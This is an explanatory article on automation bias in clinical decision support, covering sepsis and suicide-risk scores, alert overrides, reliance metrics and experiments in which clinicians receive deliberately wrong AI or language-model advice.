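# Automation bias in clinical decision support and accountability for predictions made across whole patient populations

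## Clinical alerts, risk scores and the people expected to check them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Some of it applies rules that experts wrote in advance, such as which drugs should not be prescribed together, and some applies statistical models fitted to the records of earlier patients. Hospitals, health systems and insurers all run such software. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive models within their electronic health records (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

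Clinical decision support software makes mistakes, and the people who use it catch only some of them. A clinician may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because no warning appeared. Clinicians also dismiss warnings that are correct. These errors raise the questions of how well people catch wrong output and who is accountable for a prediction that nobody was assigned to check. The second question arises because many models score every patient in a hospital or a whole health system, far more people than any clinician will examine.

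### Three systems

Suppose a doctor at Geneva University Hospitals prescribes haloperidol, an antipsychotic, for a patient who already takes amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG), which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm and sudden death. The hospital's software has a rating from 0 to 3 for about 1,800 substances and adds up the ratings of everything on the patient's prescription. Amiodarone counts for 3 and haloperidol for 2. If the total is 4 or more, a window interrupts the doctor at signing with two choices, "continue" and "cancel". No window appears for lower totals, but the doctor can see them by clicking an icon. Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*.

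Other software looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want warning before the condition is obvious. Sepsis Watch, a programme at Duke University Hospital, uses a patient's age, earlier illnesses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication to estimate the chance of sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study of the programme, reports that it updates every hour. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, produces a new score every 15 minutes for every emergency department patient and inpatient, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

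REACH VET, a suicide-prevention programme of the US Veterans Health Administration, runs once a month, less often than the other systems described here. Its model estimates the risk of suicide over the next 30 days for everyone who has had inpatient or outpatient care in the previous two years, whether or not they have an upcoming appointment. Patients with the highest scores go onto a list, and staff at their local facility review their care and try to contact them.

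### Scores, thresholds and two ways of being wrong

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a patient to express how likely an outcome is. It is not always a percentage. On the Epic sepsis score, which runs from 0 to 100, a higher number means more risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

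The alert threshold is the score above which the system notifies someone or lists the patient for action. The developer (the company or team that builds the model) may suggest a threshold, but the deploying organisation (the hospital, health system or insurer that uses it) often makes the final choice. The same threshold can have quite different effects in different places. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

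Some invented numbers show what a threshold does. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and 40 of them will develop sepsis.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model flags | 120 | 300 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 24 | 36 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model misses | 16 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 24 of 40, or 60% | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 24 of 120, or 20% | 36 of 300, or 12% |

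Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Lowering the threshold in this hospital finds 12 more patients with sepsis but also produces 168 more false alarms. A nurse who answers the alerts will soon form an impression of the positive predictive value, because she sees how often they are false. She has no comparable way to learn the sensitivity, because the patients the model misses don't trigger alerts.

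### Automation bias and alert override

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own correct judgement. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the machine's answer instead of checking.

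Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, and Lyell's team built a simulated prescribing system that could provoke both in medical students. In some scenarios, the system raised a false alert against a medicine that was safe for the patient. A student who believed the alert and left the medicine out made a commission error, acting on wrong automated advice. The same scenarios contained a medicine that the patient should not have had, but the system gave no warning about it. A student who prescribed it made an omission error, failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

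Omission errors are harder to attribute to the software, because people also overlook dangerous prescriptions when working without it. A missed error is evidence of automation bias only if the person would otherwise have caught it. Every student therefore also worked through scenarios with no decision support, and the researchers compared the two conditions.

Alert override is a clinician's dismissal of an alert without doing what it suggests. Overriding is the right response to a false alarm and avoids automation bias, but rejecting a correct alert is under-reliance, the opposite error. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides (just under a third) inappropriate because the drug combination put the patient at risk.

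Doctors who override a sound alert are not necessarily neglecting the risk. Simona and colleagues followed 154 patients in Geneva whose doctors had pressed "continue" on a QT warning. Within a week, 113 of the 123 patients on the geriatric ward and 25 of the 31 on the orthopaedic ward had an ECG, the test that shows whether the drugs are doing harm. The doctors may well have kept the prescription and monitored the heart. But only five of the ECGs gave QT risk as the reason, and doctors changed the medication of just three patients, so some of those ECGs were probably routine. An override log records which button a doctor pressed but is poor evidence of what the doctor thought, so a high override rate does not by itself show under-reliance.

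### Advice on request and scores for everyone

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a new patient with chest pain. She takes the history, examines him, orders an ECG and blood tests, and then consults an AI system for a diagnosis. Here, a clinician requests advice about one patient. Some hospitals set up medication checks the same way. The system in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* shows certain warnings only when the physician presses a check button. The answer may be wrong and the doctor may believe it, but she is already thinking about that patient, has other evidence, and will make the decision.

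Population-scale prediction means automatically scoring every patient in a large group, whether or not a clinician asked for the score. The person who receives a score may never have met the patient, and for most patients no one receives the score.

The Geneva drug alert falls between the two. The doctor did not ask for it, but it appears at the moment of signing, to the one person who can change the prescription. A sepsis or suicide-risk score has no obvious recipient, so the organisation deploying it has to appoint one. A named reviewer is an identified person who must examine a particular output before or after someone acts on it. At Duke, experience with an earlier alert suggested that frontline staff were the wrong choice because they were already worn down by the number of warnings they received. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*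 describes how the clinical team gave the job to the rapid response team's nurses instead. An organisation can also appoint no one and let the alert appear to whoever opens the chart.

### One score from record to action

The REACH VET algorithm calculates its score from personal details, diagnoses, use of services, medication and earlier suicide attempts recorded in the Veterans Health Administration's central data warehouse, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). If an attempt is missing from the record, the score comes out too low. The patient or a clinician who knows the patient well could notice the gap, but checking the records used by the model is not ordinarily anyone's job.

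The model is a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It has 61 inputs, and its weights date from 2017. Such formulas go out of date. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) cites a model for acute kidney injury that gave more false alarms over the years as the condition became less common. Nobody could see that in a single patient's chart, so an analyst has to compare thousands of scores with what happened afterwards. According to Chang and colleagues, hospitals tend to assign this work, most often to a committee for predictive models. Such a committee judges how a model performs on average and does not look at individual patients' scores.

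REACH VET flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest risk scores at each facility, rather than everyone above a fixed score. The list therefore stays at roughly 6,000 names a month, however many patients are in danger. The officials who set this cutoff could discover that it excludes too many people, but only if someone counts the deaths among both flagged and unflagged patients.

A coordinator at each facility sees the names of patients a model has flagged on a dashboard and contacts their clinicians. The clinicians then carry out a case review, in which they reconsider the treatment, try to reach the patient and document what they did. During the review, a clinician can notice that a flag makes no sense for that patient.

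McCarthy and colleagues counted how often staff completed each step. In March 2017 coordinators acknowledged 87% of the 6,334 flagged patients, but clinicians acknowledged only 51% and evaluated the care of 46%. By December 2018, with 6,624 patients on the list, those shares had risen to 98%, 91% and 88%. Staff tried to contact 86% of the patients and reached 4,020, about 61% of the list. Even a national programme with assigned reviewers took time to get most of its flagged patients reviewed. The counts don't measure how carefully clinicians considered whether the score was right.

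### The patient below the threshold

Staff are assigned work only for patients on the list. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, recomputed the scores for five months of 2018 to see what happened to the patients not on it. In an average month the model scored 6.28 million patients and placed 6,276 in the high-risk group. About 179 patients died by suicide, 3 or 4 of them in that group and the rest (98.1%) below the cutoff.

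Patients on the model's list died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients, but the list held only one patient in a thousand, so it included only about 19 of every 1,000 patients who died by suicide. The programme was already running in 2018 and might have prevented some deaths among the people it flagged, though Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal. They call patients off the list "lower risk" rather than "low risk" because many were in considerable danger but ranked below the patients on the list.

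Some patients have no usable score. The Epic Sepsis Model is unreliable in the first hour of care until a blood count comes back, and Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan began during that time.

A patient below the threshold can still get help. A doctor may notice the danger at an ordinary appointment, or a veteran may call the crisis line. But nobody has the job of checking whether the model was wrong to leave this patient out. The absence of a flag may also be falsely reassuring. Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and leaving a patient unflagged comes close to giving that advice.

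False alarms annoy clinicians, whose complaints can expose the fault. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine faulty alerts and similar tools, too few to show how common such faults are. Three false alarms were discovered because clinicians typed complaints as they overrode them. One wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" about an alert that called for drug-level monitoring, which patients need when they take cyclosporine by mouth or intravenously but not as eye drops.

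Another of the nine was an alert that failed to appear for some patients. It was meant to prompt doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were taking nothing to help them quit. Varenicline tablets help people quit smoking, but the software counted every form of varenicline as a quitting treatment, including a new nasal spray for dry eyes, so the alert did not appear for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers found the fault after he happened to see an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and checked his own organisation's drug lists.

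## Why people miss automated errors, and the arithmetic of review at scale

The researcher who found the nasal-spray fault did so by accident. Psychologists who study automation would expect people to miss many such faults even when looking for them. They worked out most of the reasons in industrial plants and flight simulators, long before health systems began scoring millions of patients.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

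In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers automate a process because they consider its human operators slow and unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that the engineers could not automate. Usually these are watching the automatic system for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring rests on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some industrial plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a clinician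 could tick a box to confirm that she has seen a risk score without noticing what the score is.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may control it no better than a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the most spending on operator training.

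Bainbridge also saw a problem that attention and practice cannot solve. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for some medical cases. A nurse cannot rework the 61 inputs of the REACH VET model in her head, but she may have spoken to the patient that morning and learned something the inputs do not include. Bainbridge's objection is stronger when the reviewer has never met the patient and reads the same record from which the model calculated the score.

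### Mosier and Skitka's experiments

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of experiments on what they called automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

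The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

On the remaining 88 events, however, the aid was right, and students who had it responded correctly to 83.03, compared with 71.85 for those without it. Students with the aid therefore got about 11 more of these events right and about 6 fewer of the other 12. Overall, they scored 88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A hospital that compared only the totals would see a real improvement but could easily miss the new kinds of error that came with it.

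The students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate, so excessive faith in the machine does not explain these errors well.

Skitka and Mosier considered two other explanations. People may act on the machine's advice without looking at anything else, or they may look at the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. Later research supports a role for the first, since people who check less information make more commission errors. But Lyell and colleagues also cite studies in which some people looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which is called "looking but not seeing". Software that forces a doctor to open the patient's chart before accepting a recommendation would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

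Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treated the two as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task gets less because it seems to be running well on its own. This account fits Skitka's students, whose joystick task was continuous.

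The attention account fits the results from Lyell's team less well. Neither interrupting some medical students during a prescribing task nor adding far more clinical detail to some scenarios made a significant difference to automation bias. A single interruption is mild compared with a shift on a busy ward, so the result doesn't refute the account. But it suggests that automation bias can occur without a heavy workload, and that giving reviewers more time may not be enough to prevent it.

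### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day from a system that is right 90% of the time sees about ten errors a day and has good reason to stay alert. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, she sees about one error every ten working days. Almost every check finds nothing wrong, and she gets little practice at recognising errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on automation that was often wrong.

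A less accurate system is not better just because reviewers catch a larger share of its errors. A system that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and reviewers who catch 80% of them miss 20. A system that is 99% accurate makes only 10 errors. Even if reviewers catch none of them, patients are better off unless those 10 errors are much more serious than the 20. In that case, though, the hospital can no longer claim that its reviewers are the safeguard.

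Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. One alert system can produce both in the same person. In the invented hospital described earlier, only 20% of the alerts at the higher threshold were correct, but 98% of the patients who triggered no alert did not develop sepsis. A nurse who works there for a few months learns to doubt the alerts and to assume that patients without one are safe. Although both lessons are accurate on average, they lead her to dismiss some true alerts and overlook patients whom the model missed.

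Bainbridge rejected the idea of deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She also mentioned a study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Two measures of reliance

An agreement rate reveals little about reliance. A doctor who accepts 90% of a system's recommendations may be deferring to it, or may have reached the same conclusions herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to tell these apart. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Two ratios describe what happened:

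**Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

**Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

In the paper's notation, RAIR = ΣCAIRᵢ ÷ ΣCAᵢ and RSR = ΣCSRᵢ ÷ ΣIAᵢ, where each term is 1 if case *i* fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. Low relative AI reliance (RAIR) means under-reliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance (RSR) means over-reliance on it. Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from the final answer which one the person relied on.

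A perfect clinician would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some AI errors are random, with no pattern a person could learn to recognise. If all of a system's errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to always follow either the clinician or the system, whichever was right more often.

An invented example shows why researchers need both ratios. Working alone on the same 100 questions, a clinician gets 70 right and an AI system gets 85. The hospital tries two versions of the software, one that gives only a recommendation and one that adds a persuasive explanation.

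| | Bare recommendation | With persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first (60 cases): final answer right | 60 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right (25 cases): clinician switches | 10 | 20 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong (10 cases): clinician keeps the answer | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong (5 cases): final answer right | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct final answers** | **78** | **84** |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 80% |
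| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% |

The explanation raises accuracy by six points and halves the clinician's resistance to wrong advice. It has only made her more compliant. Compliance raises her accuracy because there are 25 cases in which the AI could correct her and only 10 in which it could mislead her. The difference of 15 is also the AI's lead over the clinician (85 minus 70), so the better the software is relative to its user, the more accuracy improves when the user always accepts its advice. If she did that, she would score 85, slightly more than she does with the explanation. To do better than the software alone, she has to follow good advice and reject bad advice. With both ratios at 80%, she would get 88 right.

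In real experiments, overall appropriate reliance can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied both ratios to physicians answering dermatology questions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

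*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good recommendations from bad as a separate matter. A doctor might follow the software 85% of the time, which is about right if it is 85% accurate, and still reject the wrong 15% of its recommendations. Telling her to trust the software more or less would not help, because she needs better information about individual cases.

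Calculating relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires a person's answer from before they saw the AI's output, which is easy to obtain in an experiment but often missing in a hospital. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before they see the output, and that those who do may cling to their first answer. A coordinator who opens a dashboard of patients at high risk of suicide, for example, has no earlier opinion about most of them. The two ratios can describe a doctor who asks for advice about a patient with chest pain, but a health system can calculate them for its reviewers only if the reviewers judge some charts before seeing the score.

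### A million patients a month

The numbers in this example are invented. A health system scores 1,000,000 patients every month and flags the 1% with the highest scores, or 10,000 people. The outcome it wants to prevent will affect 5,000 of the million, including 1,500 of those flagged. The model's sensitivity is therefore 30% and its positive predictive value 15%. The model is useful because a flagged patient is 30 times as likely to be affected as the average patient.

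Each case review takes 15 minutes, so 10,000 reviews take 2,500 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 157 hours a month (21 days of 7.5 hours), so the health system needs 16 reviewers. Each would review about 30 charts a day, of which four or five would belong to patients who will actually be affected. Reviewing all one million patients at the same pace would take nearly 1,600 reviewers.

The reviewers wrongly accept 30% of the 8,500 false flags (2,550 people) and wrongly dismiss 10% of the 1,500 true ones (150 people).

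| | Will be affected | Will not be affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reviewer accepts | 1,350 | 2,550 | 3,900 |
| Flagged, reviewer dismisses | 150 | 5,950 | 6,100 |
| Not flagged, no review | 3,500 | 986,500 | 990,000 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **995,000** | **1,000,000** |

The review helps by removing 5,950 false flags. Of the patients who then receive an intervention, 35% need it, compared with 15% of those on the original list. The reviewers make 2,700 errors in 10,000 decisions, so they are right 73% of the time. Accuracy is a bad way to judge this work, because a reviewer who dismissed every flag without opening a chart would be right 85% of the time and would help nobody.

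Of the 5,000 people who will be affected, 3,650 get no help from the programme. Reviewers dismissed 150 of them, and the other 3,500 (96%) never came before a reviewer. If training eliminated every reviewer error, the programme would reach 1,500 people instead of 1,350, or 30% of those affected instead of 27%. No reviewer made an error about the 3,500. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for harms like these, where it is hard to find anyone who should answer for them.

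If the health system lowered the threshold to flag the top 2%, the workload would double and some of the 3,500 would be flagged, but the rest would still be missed. To learn how many people the model misses, and what they have in common, someone has to examine patients it did not flag.

One way is to review the charts of 10,000 unflagged patients chosen at random, which would take another 2,500 hours and find about 35 people who were going to be affected. An analyst could estimate from those 35 cases that the model misses between 2,400 and 4,700 people a month. That would show that the problem is large, but the sample would find only 1% of the people the model missed.

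Even this estimate assumes that reviewers recognise every affected patient they see, and the work would closely resemble the vigilance task that Bainbridge described. Only one unflagged patient in 283 will be affected, so a reviewer reading 30 charts a day would see one about every nine working days. The health system could mix the sampled charts with the flagged ones so that reviewers see affected patients more often. It could also hide the scores until the reviewer has given an opinion, which would serve as the first answer needed to calculate the reliance ratios.

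The other way is to audit the model after outcomes are known, comparing them with the scores for all one million patients, as Harris and colleagues did for REACH VET. An analyst can do this without reading a million charts or guessing who will be affected. But the audit comes too late to help the patients it counts. It can help later patients if it shows, for example, that the model misses people whose earlier diagnoses are absent from the record, and if someone at the health system has the authority to change the model or the threshold.

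## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Comparing a model's scores with outcomes shows how many errors it made, but not how those errors affected the clinicians who saw them. Researchers study this effect by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. Most of the experiments use short written cases, called vignettes, or stored images with an established answer. The researchers either plant errors in the advice or use a real model that makes its own mistakes.

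The measured harm of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose clinicians answer 70% of questions correctly on their own, 85% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no advice, but by 30 compared with right advice. The larger figure includes the 15 points that right advice would have added. Experiments that collect answers before and after the advice, as the reliance ratios require, have a different weakness, because some people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

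### Alerts and mammograms

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 systematic review of 74 studies, *Automation bias*, proposed measuring the bias by counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the review's range for such changes as 6% to 11%. It also cites a meta-analysis of this early research, in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. The increase is relative, so clinicians who would make 20 wrong decisions in 100 without the software would make about 25 with its faulty advice.

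Lyell and colleagues found much larger effects with their simulated prescribing system. Each of their 120 medical students worked through nine scenarios, three with correct alerts, three with faulty ones and three with none. Students missed the dangerous prescription 49.1% of the time without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% when the faulty software failed to warn them. They left out a safe medicine 7.4% of the time without alerts and 64.3% when a false alert warned against it.

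The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert. Few of the students had much knowledge of their own to check the software against. Only seven had any training in electronic prescribing, and without help the students missed almost half of the dangerous prescriptions. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, the results imply that this software would have to be right in about two-thirds of scenarios to do more good than harm.

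Experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Sánchez (2026) describes the procedure in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and diagnosis. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

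| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI suggestions, so nobody knows how many of these mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own. The drop of 37 to 60 points is the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, so the harm from wrong advice alone was probably smaller.

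A British eye-tracking study did include unassisted reading, and tested the opposite fault, in which the AI fails to mark a cancer. According to Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unassisted to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. Still, the result supports the worry that clinicians are reassured when the AI flags nothing.

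Sánchez also cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some of the effect of wrong AI advice may have little to do with its coming from a machine.

### Wrong answers from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a wrong diagnosis in the same fluent prose as a right one. Training might help physicians notice the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult suggestions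 from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half received the suggestions unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes.

Three physicians who did not know who had received which suggestions graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with altered ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians in the altered group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the unaltered group.

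According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The averages therefore include physicians who never saw an error, and the effect on those who did was probably larger. Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the altered suggestions made them perform worse than they would have without it. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped these physicians even though it did not fully protect them from the errors.

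Errors that researchers write may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes. Chanda and colleagues used a model's own mistakes. Their system, CORA, finds relevant passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and a language model answers a multiple-choice question using those passages and cites them. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to revise their own.

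The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in about one in eight of the 736 decisions, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored around 87.5%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician switched to a wrong answer in 17 of them (35%). When CORA agreed with a right first answer, physicians abandoned it only about 1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because agreement is reassuring, but second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain most of the 17 switches.

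In the 48 decisions, physicians were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they judged that no source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support (92%), and in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported CORA (34.8%). Apparent support also made physicians more willing to accept good advice. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34.0% of the time if none did.

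Physicians had reason to take the citations seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the rest. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians could not reliably tell the difference. If a hospital adds citations so that doctors can check the software, doctors may instead trust an answer because it has a citation, without checking that the source supports it.

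The evidence for this comes from 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval around the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been quicker to find a source convincing. If so, their doubt would explain both the favourable rating and the change of mind.

### Learning from what happens to patients

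Clinicians sometimes find out how a patient fared, and could learn from these outcomes that the software is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would do so. It recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments, each about a fictitious disease and an unproven drug. Every physician saw 60 patients, one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

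The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. The physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other, so they overestimated the drug's effectiveness for the first group and were about right for the second.

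In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the other, although the correct rating was zero for both.

Physicians who followed the labels got little evidence for questioning them. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. A clinician who acts on risk scores can have the same difficulty, because she rarely sees how flagged patients would have done if she had not intervened. But lack of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and most of those patients recovered, yet the physicians still thought the drug worked moderately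 well for this group.

With or without an AI system, people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. Neither experiment included physicians who saw the patients without labels, so the best measure of the AI's effect is the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups. Physicians were asked for their opinions of AI only in the first experiment, where those opinions made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

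Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have had good reason to defer. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, doctors learn to work within established classifications, and nobody had told them that this classification was untested. This is a fair defence of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 registered nurses and nine physicians each saw 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After every case, they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points for their decision. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

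These participants could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. They accepted more than 83% of the right recommendations and reported less trust in the wrong ones, but they often accepted the wrong ones too. The figures are rough because an online panel company supplied the participants and nobody verified their credentials. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong advice may be slightly higher.

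### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Other experiments found clinicians relying on AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic vignettes, half of them with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

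*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found something similar among doctors examining patients' images for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The AI improved their decisions overall, but they disregarded its correct indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it. Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists relied little on AI. The confidence that helped the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resist wrong suggestions may lead other experts to reject correct ones. Telling senior doctors to be more sceptical of software could therefore make some of them less accurate.

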